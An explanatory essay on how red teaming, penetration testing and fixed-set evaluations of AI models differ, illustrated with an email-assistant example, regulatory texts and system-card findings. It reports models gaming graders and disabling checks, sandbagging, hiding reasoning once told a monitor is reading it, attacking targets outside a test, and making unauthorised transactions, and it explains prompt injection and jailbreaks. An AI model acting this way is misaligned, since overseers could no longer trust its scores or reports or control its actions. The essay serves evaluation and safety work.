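# Red teaming, penetration testing and fixed-set evaluations of AI models: how they differ

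## What the three tests are and where they came from

Companies that build AI models test them before and after release, and outside researchers and governments run their own tests. Much of this work takes one of three forms. In a *fixed-set evaluation*, testers settle the cases, the scoring rule and usually a pass mark before they run the model. *Red teaming* is an adversarial search for failures in which testers choose each input based on what they have just seen. A *penetration test* is an authorised attempt, within an agreed scope and budget, to defeat a stated protection of a system.

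People often confuse these tests, partly because they now use "red teaming" for almost any probing of a chatbot, and partly because the practices overlap. Red teamers may start from a list of known attacks, and penetration testers also have to search for weaknesses. But the results are different kinds of evidence and support different decisions. A fixed-set evaluation might show that a model handled 98 percent of the prepared cases, a red team might find four conversations in which it did something bizarre, and a penetration test might show that two people spent ten days trying to reach the private files and failed.

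Four terms apply to all three tests. The *model* is the trained network alone. The *system* is the network with its filters, tools, permissions and interface, which is what a user interacts with. A *build* is one version of either, including its instructions, so a developer can create a new build without retraining by rewording the instructions or swapping a filter. A *safeguard* is anything that should prevent a harmful output or action, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, a filter on what it writes, or a permission check before it sends a file.

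### One email assistant, three failures

Suppose a language model works as an email assistant. It reads a user's inbox, answers questions about it, drafts replies and can send messages. Its developers have trained it to refuse some requests, such as those for threats or forged invoices, and have added a check meant to stop it from sending private files to anyone the user has not approved.

Suppose users complain that an assistant refuses harmless requests. For example, it won't write a stern letter to a landlord about a broken boiler because the request resembles a threat. One such case is easy to find, but the developers need to know how often it happens, so they use a fixed-set evaluation. They collect, say, 1,000 ordinary requests that the assistant should carry out, define what counts as a refusal, and decide that a build may refuse at most 2 percent. A *harness*, the software that presents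 test cases to a model, gives it tools and records what it does, runs the set. A *grader* (a person, a program or another model) decides whether each output counts as a failure. If the build refuses 35 requests, its refusal rate is 3.5 percent and it fails. The developers can run the same requests on a new build next month and compare the rates.

Suppose the assistant has a flaw that nobody anticipated. When it summarises a long quarrel between two colleagues, it sometimes goes on to draft a reply in the voice of the angrier one. No prepared case covers this, but a red teamer could find it by chance. She might notice one oddly hostile sentence in a summary, then try a longer thread, a nastier one, and one with three people in it, until she can reproduce the flaw at will. Red teamers use the same method to look for *jailbreaks*, inputs by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards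 should prevent, rewording each attempt after reading the last refusal.

An outsider can also attack an AI agent, which is a model that acts through tools, by hiding instructions in data the agent reads. This is called *prompt injection*, or agent hijacking, and it is meant to turn the agent from its user's task. For example, a stranger sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction addressed to the assistant. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant mistakes the instruction for an order from its user and forwards a folder of private files. The user is normally the victim of a prompt injection, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker.

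Here the developers know exactly what must not happen, so they can use a penetration test. They start with a *threat model*, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. For instance, the attacker might be an outsider who wants the files, can send the user email but cannot log in, and has two weeks. The developers set up a test account with dummy files, agree with the testers which machines are off limits, and let them try anything within those limits. If the testers get the files out, they report how they did it. They may also report an *attack success rate*, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. If an attack works in 12 of 50 tries, the rate is 24 percent, provided everyone has agreed what counts as success, including whether to count a case where the assistant drafts the forwarding message but asks before sending it.

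When any of the three tests reveals a failure, the developers can turn it into a *regression test*, which they rerun on each later build to check whether the failure has returned. Repairs can also cause new failures. For example, a stricter filter against buried instructions might make the assistant refuse to write a boiler letter that it wrote last month. A case that the old build handled correctly and the new one gets wrong is called a *negative flip*.

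### Telling them apart

Four questions separate the tests. The last row of the table adds the failure of the email assistant that each one suits.

| | Fixed-set evaluation | Red teaming | Penetration test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the testers settle in advance? | The inputs, the scoring rule and usually the pass mark | Neither the inputs nor the exact failure; at most a broad area of concern | The protection to defeat, the scope and the budget, but not the inputs |
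| Who chooses the inputs? | Whoever wrote the set, before the run | The tester, one at a time, after seeing the last output | The tester, using whatever the threat model allows an attacker |
| What counts as a result? | A rate, to hold against a threshold | A failure that somebody can show, and ideally reproduce | A working route past the protection, or a record of attempts that failed |
| Which decision does it feed? | Whether a build passes, and whether it is better or worse than the last one | What to repair, and what to start measuring | Whether to rely on this protection against this attacker |
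| Which failure of the email assistant does it suit? | Refusing harmless requests too often | Drafting replies in the angrier colleague's voice | Forwarding private files on a stranger's hidden instruction |

The question about inputs settles most doubtful cases. An attacker fixes *static attacks* before seeing the target and revises *adaptive attacks* in response to it. When a company runs a list of last year's jailbreaks through a harness, the attacks are static and the exercise is a fixed-set evaluation, however hostile the prompts are and whatever the team is called. An adaptive attacker can also be a program that searches for a working prompt by rewriting it after each refusal, much as a person would.

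Red teaming and penetration testing are harder to separate because both are adaptive, but they differ in their goals. Testers asked to see what goes wrong with the assistant are red teaming, and they may come back with the angry-colleague problem, which a penetration tester would have had no reason to pursue. If the same people are asked to get the dummy files out of one account by Friday, using only email, they are doing a penetration test. A lot of real work presumably falls in between.

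### Where the names come from

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red teaming" to US military exercises in which some of the military's own people played the enemy and probed for weak points. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy during the Cold War. The paper also repeats a suggestion that the practice, though not the name, may go back much further, to the Catholic Church's devil's advocate, who from the thirteenth century argued against people nominated for sainthood.

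Computer security specialists then borrowed the word. In 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explained that a red team in computer security tries to get into a physical location or a network while a blue team defends it. Security specialists also distinguish a red-team exercise from a penetration test. The defenders normally know that a penetration test is coming. A red team adds surprise and may trick staff or walk into the building, so it imitates a real intruder more closely.

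Penetration testing developed around the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which many people used at once over communication lines. At a security conference in June 1965, hosted by a US government contractor, the System Development Corporation, someone said that one of the firm's employees had easily undermined the safeguards on its own time-sharing machine. Attendees asked for studies of how to break such protection. By the 1970s government and industry were sponsoring "tiger teams" to attempt break-ins, and the teams got into virtually every system they tried. James P. Anderson, whose company studied the Pentagon's time-sharing system for the US Air Force, set out the steps of what is recognisably a penetration test with a known goal: find a weakness, design an attack around it, test the attack, seize a line in use, enter, and recover information. Analysts at RAND, the defence think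 tank, recommended the method partly because someone trying to break in develops a frame of mind that is hard to imitate.

(The phrase "tiger team" is slightly older than this use of it. In 1964 an aerospace engineer applied it to specialists who tracked down every possible source of failure in a spacecraft subsystem, which sounds more like red teaming in the AI sense.)

Fixed-set evaluation comes from machine-learning research and did not begin as a way to simulate an enemy. Researchers train a model on one set of examples and score it on another that they have held back. They share these test sets, or *benchmarks*, so that rival groups can compare results. ImageNet, whose yearly contest in recognising objects in photographs began in 2010, is a famous example. GLUE, in 2018, combined nine language tasks. Safety testers use the same format with risky or borderline prompts.

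### How red teaming came to mean prompting a chatbot

The idea of an AI red team is several years older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. After that, the work people meant by the phrase changed. Gillespie and colleagues write that red teaming for generative AI still often concerns the model's security, but increasingly means provoking the model into hateful, pornographic, biased or wrong output before a user does.

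The exercises called red teaming differed a good deal. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 experts test it, most of them from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that polices harmful content on online platforms. Anthropic asked several hundred untrained crowdworkers to try to make its chatbot behave badly, and had the same people judge whether its answers were harmful. In August 2023, more than 2,000 volunteers, some of them children, attacked language models at DEF CON, a hacker convention in the United States.

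The White House co-hosted that contest, which probably did more than anything else to make the new meaning familiar to the public. Players typed prompts to eight models, trying to complete challenges such as getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or reveal a fake credit card number. CSET acknowledged the appeal of prompting, which anybody can try without access to a model's inner workings, but objected that it is more like stress testing ordinary software than what a security red team does. Prompting leaves out AI systems that don't take text, as well as model theft, tampering with training data, and other security concerns. Google and Nvidia had published broader accounts of their own practice. Google's included attempts to copy a model and to plant a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger word.

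The credit card challenge looks like a small penetration test, because the organisers named the secret and each player either extracted it or failed.

### What official texts ask for

The US government officially adopted the loose sense in President Biden's executive order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The order defines "AI red-teaming" as structured testing to find flaws in an AI system, such as discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do this testing, but the order doesn't require them. Read literally, the definition would cover running those 1,000 harmless requests through the email assistant, since the effort is structured and looks for flaws.

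The definition mattered because the order attached duties to red teaming. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington policy group, explained at the time that the order directed the standards agency NIST to write guidelines for AI red teaming and required companies developing powerful foundation models to report the results of tests under those guidelines to the government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), so the definition no longer binds anyone.

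The EU AI Act's *Article 55*, which took effect on 2 August 2025, requires adversarial testing but does not use the term "red teaming". It covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could spread across the EU market. Their providers must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. As part of that evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection. The article does not expressly require a penetration test, though a provider might well infer that duty from the cybersecurity requirement. *Recital 114*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for both internal and independent external testing.

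The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary document that providers may use to show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists, though adherence is not conclusive proof. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Signatories undertake to run state-of-the-art evaluations. The chapter lists question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red teaming and other adversarial testing, and human uplift studies (experiments on how much a model improves what people can do) as examples, but it requires every signatory's evaluations to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Signatories must also check that their safeguards work under adversarial pressure, for instance against jailbreaks or attackers who retrain the model to remove its refusals.

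The code also uses "red teaming" in an appendix on checking the company's own security. Signatories agree there to regular independent security reviews where appropriate, competitive bug bounties (payments to outsiders who report flaws), and "frequent red-teaming" to validate network and physical access controls. This is the older security meaning, and much of the work could be called penetration testing, though the appendix doesn't use that term. The same word therefore covers attacks that test what a model will say and attacks on the networks and buildings where a company keeps it. A provider that had done only one of these could truthfully report that it had carried out red teaming.

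The code also uses fixed-set results to help decide whether a model needs evaluation by independent outsiders for a given risk. A provider can skip that evaluation if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. To qualify, the new model must, among other conditions, score no higher than the reference model on suitable lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin. Lower is better here because the scores are a proxy for dangerous capability. The choice of questions therefore matters a lot, since a modest prepared set can help excuse a provider from a much more thorough examination.

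### The argument over the word

Because "red teaming" is such a broad term, people disagree about what it should cover. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explained the security field's objection soon after the executive order appeared. Most traditional definitions centre on imitating an attacker's methods against an organisation's defences, it said, but the order had made red teaming an umbrella term that arguably also covers penetration tests, bug bounties and automated scanning. The Center argued that each of these has its own method and that traditional red teaming should not replace them.

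Others accept the broad use. CSET (2025) reported that participants at its December 2024 workshop generally agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial methods. It also reported that some red teamers and researchers argue these methods are not always necessary, because the term now covers safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary.

This view has some merit, because plenty of harm has no attacker behind it. The email assistant drafts its angry replies for an innocent user, and Gillespie and colleagues note that people can draw biased or hateful output from a model inadvertently. Testers who only imitated hostile outsiders could miss all of that. But the stricter definition has the advantage that it specifies what a team should try. If the testers are meant to imitate "a criminal with a free account and a weekend", a reader can judge whether they did. If red teaming can mean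 "any probing", someone who learns only that a company has red-teamed its model cannot tell whether anybody tried hard.

Defined by its method, red teaming is testing in which people try to make the system fail and choose each input after seeing the last output. This definition excludes prepared lists of inputs but includes the search for accidental failures, and it doesn't specify whom the testers imitate. A security professional may still find it too broad.

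The choice of word can also affect outside researchers' legal protection. US law gives some protection to people who look for security holes in good faith, including an exemption from part of the copyright statute. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warned that it was unclear whether people who test a model for bias, or try to get around its content rules, have the same protection, since that work is not strictly about cybersecurity. It asked agencies to clarify this and to extend the protections where they fell short.

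CSET raises another confusion, between red teaming and *capability elicitation*, which is testing a system to learn what it can do. Suppose a tester asks the email assistant for a phishing message, a fake email that tricks people into giving up a password, and gets a clumsy one. The output alone doesn't show whether a safeguard spoiled the answer or the model is bad at phishing. To find out, the tester has to run the same request on a version without the safeguard, and CSET suggests that exercises meant to test a model's defences should perhaps always include such a version. Official guidance differs on whether to separate the two kinds of testing. A UK government paper on emerging safety processes at frontier AI companies put "Model Evaluations and Red Teaming" under a single heading. The European Commission code has separate provisions for drawing out what a model can do and for testing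 whether its safeguards hold under attack. It also says that evaluation teams should get access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards.

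## How fixed-set evaluations work and what they miss

Testers often run several fixed sets together as a *suite*. They choose the questions, the software and the marking rules, and each choice can change the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model released in September 2026, contains a suite small enough to follow from start to finish. It has four sets of biology questions, which OpenAI uses to help decide how strictly to guard a model.

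### From a worry to a decision

The testers first define the failure they want to detect. Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. A set of questions can't measure that directly. OpenAI hypothesised that one of a novice's main obstacles is practical laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and *tacit knowledge*, the know-how that people pick up at the bench and seldom write down. All four sets test for this skill instead, so a high score is worrying. If novices get stuck somewhere else, accurate scores could still support the wrong decision.

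Testers then write or collect the cases. For one set, scientists with PhDs transcribed 52 procedures they had used in their own labs and wrote three questions about each, describing a mistake and the failed result. For another, OpenAI took 108 published multiple-choice questions and removed the options, which makes them harder and more realistic. Testers can also sample real use. OpenAI does this for its tests of sensitive conversations, and deliberately picks the kind that earlier models handled badly. Hard cases leave room to measure improvement, but OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. If a developer filled the email assistant's test set with letters that the last build refused, its error rate wouldn't represent ordinary traffic either.

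The testers then choose the harness and its settings, including how long the model may reason, which tools it has and whether the outer filters are on. The right settings depend on what they want to learn. OpenAI ran its conversation tests without the outer filters to see how the model itself behaves. For some biology tests at a more dangerous level, called "Critical", it also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model without the usual refusals.

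The grader is easy to build when the answers are fixed. In the virology set, each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. Free-form answers are harder to grade. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) describe how they grade conversations at Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing. Two reviewers can disagree about whether anything went wrong in the same conversation, so Scale writes its scoring rules first. Its graders also judge the request before they read the reply, because the same request looks more malicious when the reply is dangerous than when it is harmless.

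Someone then has to check the grader, usually by rereading a sample of its verdicts. When OpenAI's staff did this for a test of whether Astra asks permission before acting, they found that most of the apparent misses came from mismatches between two automatic judges, which sometimes flagged different file operations as having needed the user's approval.

The testers also need a rule for combining the answers into a score. Refusals complicate scoring in the biology suite, because a model that refuses a question may well be able to answer it. OpenAI therefore reports a second score that counts every refusal as a success, which gives a cautious upper bound.

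| Set | Questions | Threshold | Where the threshold comes from | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | Roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Published lab procedures | 108 | 54% | 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 60 | 80% | The experts' most common answers, marked as if one person had given them | 63.33% | 90.00% |
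| Unpublished lab procedures | 156 | 36.4% | 80th percentile of 12 PhD scientists | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided as a precaution to treat the model as High, which brings in stronger safeguards. By raw scores, it would have crossed only two. Its raw score on the tacit-knowledge set was equivalent to 38 right answers out of 60, well below the threshold, and it crossed only when the 16 or so refusals were added.

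OpenAI calls these thresholds "indicative" and considers them alongside red teaming, outside tests and laboratory studies. It says further laboratory work may change its conclusion. It suspects that two of the sets whose thresholds Astra crossed are *saturated*, or close to it, meaning that newer models have little room to improve on them, and it may retire both.

Where to put a threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, observe that benchmarks help people set minimum standards but rarely define what performance would be adequate for a given policy. OpenAI's thresholds compare the model with experts, though the worry is how much a novice would gain. OpenAI says most of the thresholds for its four Critical tests were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra crossed none of the four. On one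 test, in which a model predicts how well variants of a viral shell will package, the threshold was 0.600. Astra scored 0.528 and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.529, so both would have crossed a threshold of 0.5.

### What suites detect well

Once testers have defined a failure, a fixed set of tasks can measure how often it happens and reveal differences between models that are too small to notice by reading conversations. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models and had both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol redo the last step of each. An automatic monitor flagged 34 of Astra's attempts (0.063 percent) and 73 of Sol's (0.135 percent) for serious overreach, such as deleting stored data without asking. At those rates, a set of 1,000 tasks would have produced about one flag for each model, too few to tell the models apart. The breakdown by type of failure also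 matters, because Astra drew fewer flags overall but more for searching for passwords and other credentials.

Test suites can also show that a new model is worse than an older one in some respect. Anthropic reported that, in its standard safety tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests but gave undesirable answers to harmful single-message requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

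Comparisons between models are less fair when testers have picked the cases to defeat one of them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, against 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of that gap may come from the choice of prompts. OpenAI says in the system card that attacker programs wrote the prompts in its static jailbreak set to get past earlier GPT models, so it expects those models to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker program that OpenAI had not used to train Astra. This helps show that Astra didn't just learn to resist one program's attacks, but the comparison with the older models is still uneven.

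Fixed-set evaluations are perhaps best suited to measuring excessive refusal, since harmless requests are plentiful and few people would report a small annoyance like a wrongful refusal. OpenAI's biology refusal tests show why a suite needs harmless requests. Astra handled 99.8 percent of the most severe requests safely, up from 94.3 percent for Sol, but it wrongly refused 2.2 percent of benign requests, about twice Sol's 1.1 percent. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran its own set and found a similar tradeoff. Astra refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, against Sol's 66.2 percent, and allowed 95.3 percent of the benign ones, against 99 percent. OpenAI says in its overview of its general safety tests that Astra improved on both counts, but that isn't true in biology.

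Scale's cyber-misuse test shows how much models can differ. Oathout and colleagues call their work red teaming, but this part is a fixed-set evaluation of 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts cover eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for persuading a model to cooperate. Scale ran them on six models in September 2026 and published the results that November. A language model graded the replies, marking a reply as a violation if it was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an *open-weight* model (one that anybody can download and run), produced violations on 44 percent of the prompts. Every closed model from a leading developer stayed under 16 percent, and the best two stayed under 1 percent.

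Scale has a commercial interest in showing that models need testing, and the result depends on its own prompts and grader. Still, only a very bad grader could produce the whole gap between 44 percent and less than 1 percent. The more serious limitation is that the figure counts only violations. A model that refused everything would score zero, even though Scale says that refusing a legitimate security question is also a failure. The prompts are also single messages, while the same article advises testing a model as attackers use it, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs.

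### Broken questions, leaked answers and bad graders

A suite is only as good as its questions, and audits of famous benchmarks have found many bad ones. In SWE-bench Verified, a model repairs faults in real software, and tests then check the repair. In February 2026, OpenAI reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark is flawed. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

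The two faults can make each other worse. A test that accepts only something close to the original programmer's repair gives a model that has memorised that repair an advantage over one that solves the problem in its own way. Switching to a harder benchmark did not fix this. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, also in 2026, found about 30 percent of its tasks broken.

If a model's training data included the test material, researchers call the test *contaminated*. The system card gives an example from ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can exploit 41 known security flaws in a browser component. Astra scored 100 percent, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. But on one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and succeeded with that instead. OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated. OpenAI also built a second set using only flaws disclosed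 after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that set, so memory can't explain the whole improvement.

Answers can also leak during the test. In late 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, reviewed records of models at work and found them looking up solutions to hacking exercises online. On coding tasks, some models found newer versions of the software they were supposed to repair. OpenAI found a different leak in a set of protein questions. Each question had five candidate answers, and the model wasn't supposed to know how many were right. Some unfinished versions of the model worked out that there was only one from a setting in the harness whose name included "single_true". OpenAI is retiring the set, partly for this reason.

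CAISI distinguishes this kind of leak from "grader gaming", in which a model exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. The model then scores higher without showing the skill the test was meant to measure. Some models crashed a server with a flood of traffic when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. Others switched off the checks in the code they were meant to repair.

Graders can also wrongly lower a model's score. OpenAI found that the public grader for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding security flaws, could not reliably trace the cause of a crash, which limited every model's score. It had another AI agent investigate each cause instead. A customer-service test of Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to judge. The blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's account in *Claude Opus 4.5*. The marking scheme required the model to refuse to modify a booking or order, but the model found an unanticipated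 way to help the customer, so the grader recorded a failure. Anthropic praised this as creative problem solving, but also noted that a more explicit policy stopped the model from exploiting the loophole. Whether the grader was wrong depends on what the company in the test wanted its policy to forbid.

### How the harness and the scoring rule change the result

Even with good questions and a sound grader, the same model can get very different scores depending on the harness used to test it. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on the same day, using its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9 percent with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The lower score is better for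 comparing Astra with a rival, though the higher one may be closer to what a customer could get from it.

In safety tests, the instructions are often the most important part of the harness. OpenAI tested its models in simulated offices, with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions, and counted unintended outcomes. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0 percent of the relevant tests, but the rate fell to 7.4 percent when OpenAI added a written policy saying when to stop and ask the user. For Astra, a newer model, the rate fell from 6.8 to 4.3 percent. Users get the policy by default, so a comparison without it would exaggerate the difference they see between the two models. Anthropic similarly found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where it receives safety instructions, than when developers connected to it without any.

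The scoring rule can even reverse a ranking. HealthBench marks answers to health questions against a list of points, so a longer answer has more chances to collect them. GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 on it and Astra 56.9. But GPT-5.5 also wrote more, about 2,300 characters on average against Astra's 1,760. OpenAI adjusts for this by taking points off answers longer than 2,000 characters and adding them to shorter ones, which puts Astra ahead by 58.3 to 56.5. The adjustment is reasonable, but the order of the two models depends on it. (OpenAI also had to correct Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing them, because it had misconfigured the original run.)

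Testers must also decide how many attempts to allow. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, estimated how often at least one of 15 prompt injections would succeed in a given scenario, and got 8.5 percent for Astra and 27.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. An average over single attempts would give lower figures for both. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 200 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁵, or about 7 percent. A rate per attempt may be good enough for accidental failures, but it understates the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

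Cheating complicates the scoring further. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it counted the runs in which the model cheated.

### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Many now write out their intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and researchers can search it for remarks about tests or graders. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original conversations. In its own scenarios, Apollo Research, an outside group that looks for deception by AI models,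 found rates of 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 percent at the maximum.

This makes good results harder to interpret. In one of Apollo's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in only 17 of 10,000. But Apollo doesn't regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to examine it.

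Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra hard hacking exercises in a simulated network where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and attacked other targets. Astra often reasoned that the environment might be fake, and AISI couldn't tell how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the result is less alarming than it looks. However, AISI noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated.

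The evidence so far is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. Astra drew 53 percent fewer serious flags than Sol on the full set of coding tasks, and 57 percent fewer after OpenAI removed every task in which either model had shown signs of awareness of being tested. So the awareness that Astra expressed doesn't seem to account for its improvement. But this check works only if a model that suspects a test writes that down.

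Another of OpenAI's experiments casts doubt on that. OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server while a monitor read its chain of thought. The monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra that the monitor existed, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. Astra carried out some successful attacks without writing any reasoning. The experiment was about monitoring rather than tests, but it shows that a model's written reasoning can change when the model is told who is reading it.

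A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This would matter a great deal for the biology suite, where a low score can mean weaker safeguards. When OpenAI asked its models to underperform on a multiple-choice set about dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor that read the chain of thought caught Astra on fewer than 11 percent of the questions it deliberately got wrong, but caught GPT-5.6 Sol on nearly all of its own. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment isn't evidence that it sandbags unprompted. OpenAI concluded that if Astra ever tried to sandbag covertly, the company probably couldn't catch it reliably.

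### Official guidance

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to good practice for these tests and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide, which CAISI prepared, covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every goal, but considers them particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money.

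NIST (2025) drew a more specific remedy from CAISI's earlier work on cheating, urging evaluators to use tools that search the records of each run and to share what they find. Publishing the records also helps. NIST explains that when people discovered that models could exploit a project's git history (the stored record of changes to its code) on SWE-bench, they could check public logs to see which leaderboard results it had affected. A separate NIST publication covers the statistical uncertainty in benchmark scores.

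The obvious defence against contamination is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, NIST launched AITE, a programme that tests models on data their developers have never seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test Data* reported. It will start with models that handle both images and text. Secrecy should make memorised answers much rarer, but it doesn't fix a flawed grader or stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. It also makes the questions harder for outsiders to check.

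NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies that work on measuring AI, followed with an international guide in July 2026. The guide covers automated evaluations, but not how to build them or interpret their results. It also excludes red-team testing, including automated refusal tests, which it classes as red teaming even though their prompts may be fixed in advance.

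## How red teaming works and what it finds

A fixed test set only covers failures that its creators thought of. Red teamers search for the rest, and developers plan that search in some detail. OpenAI has brought in outside testers for its leading models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs these campaigns.

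### Planning a campaign

The organisers begin with what they don't yet know about the model. They choose areas to test by looking at early test results, topics that caused trouble before, and how people will probably use the new product. Ideally, they give each area a few open questions and a threat model. For the email assistant, they might ask how it treats people who appear in the inbox but aren't its user. That question is broad enough that a tester could find the angry-colleague problem without being told about it.

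Who should do the testing depends on the questions it is meant to answer. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity and the chance that the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, misleading images and stereotypes mattered more, so OpenAI needed testers with different experience. Company staff usually set the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside testers then widen or narrow them. Staff can also run the whole exercise when secrecy or legal problems rule out outsiders, but people have less reason to trust a company's tests of its own product.

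In open-ended red teaming, testers get a description of the model and a lot of freedom. In a more structured exercise, they also get specific areas to test, a threat model and a reporting format. The interface also affects how they work. A chat window encourages exploration, while a data-labelling tool steers testers into narrower tasks and produces tidier records. An API lets them send prompts from a script.

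OpenAI asks each tester to record the prompt and the output (or the whole conversation), the type of problem, how serious it is, and how they judged that. These details let the developers study the failure and perhaps build an automated test from it.

Staff then check whether a rule in the company's policy covers each example and, if so, whether the output breaks it. If no rule applies, they have to write one or change what they want the model to do. Suppose the testers of the email assistant report a forged invoice and the reply in the angrier colleague's voice. The invoice breaks a rule, but the reply probably doesn't, because nobody wrote a rule about whose side a draft should take. The developers must first decide what the assistant should have done. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

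### Which build the testers see

The organisers also choose which build to hand over, and this affects what the testers can find. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access.

| Build | What testers can learn | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do at an early stage, and how risky it is before anyone adds protection | How safe the finished product will be; often also the model's full ability, since early versions are harder to use |
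| Unreleased model with some safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold, and what further training has added to its abilities | How the outer filters will change the result |
| Unreleased system with model and system safeguards | Whether the filters and refusals work together | Protections that operate only in live use, such as monitoring and action against abusive accounts |
| Released product | How the whole system behaves as users meet it | Nothing about the current product's safeguards, but the findings arrive after users have access |

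If testers get the email assistant before the developers have added the check on private files, they may report that it will send a folder to anyone who asks. That is true of that build but may not be true of the finished product. If testers get only the finished product, a filter can hide what the model behind it would do. Developers also keep updating products after release, so an old finding may no longer apply.

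### What open search has found

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, could listen and answer in speech. During red teaming, it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice without being asked. An evaluation made for text chatbots could hardly have covered this. The imitation created a risk of fraud and impersonation, and it was also a product fault, since the assistant was supposed to use one of its preset voices. OpenAI used the recordings to build safeguards and a test that detects when the voice strays from the preset one.

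Testers of DALL-E 2 found they could get past its defences against sexual images by using "visual synonyms", which are requests for things that look like what the filter blocks. OpenAI strengthened the defences before releasing the system. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 revealed further gaps, including some that allowed misleading images and images of self-harm. Testers of GPT-4 found that it could encode and decode text, which led OpenAI to study whether one model could encode a message that another could read.

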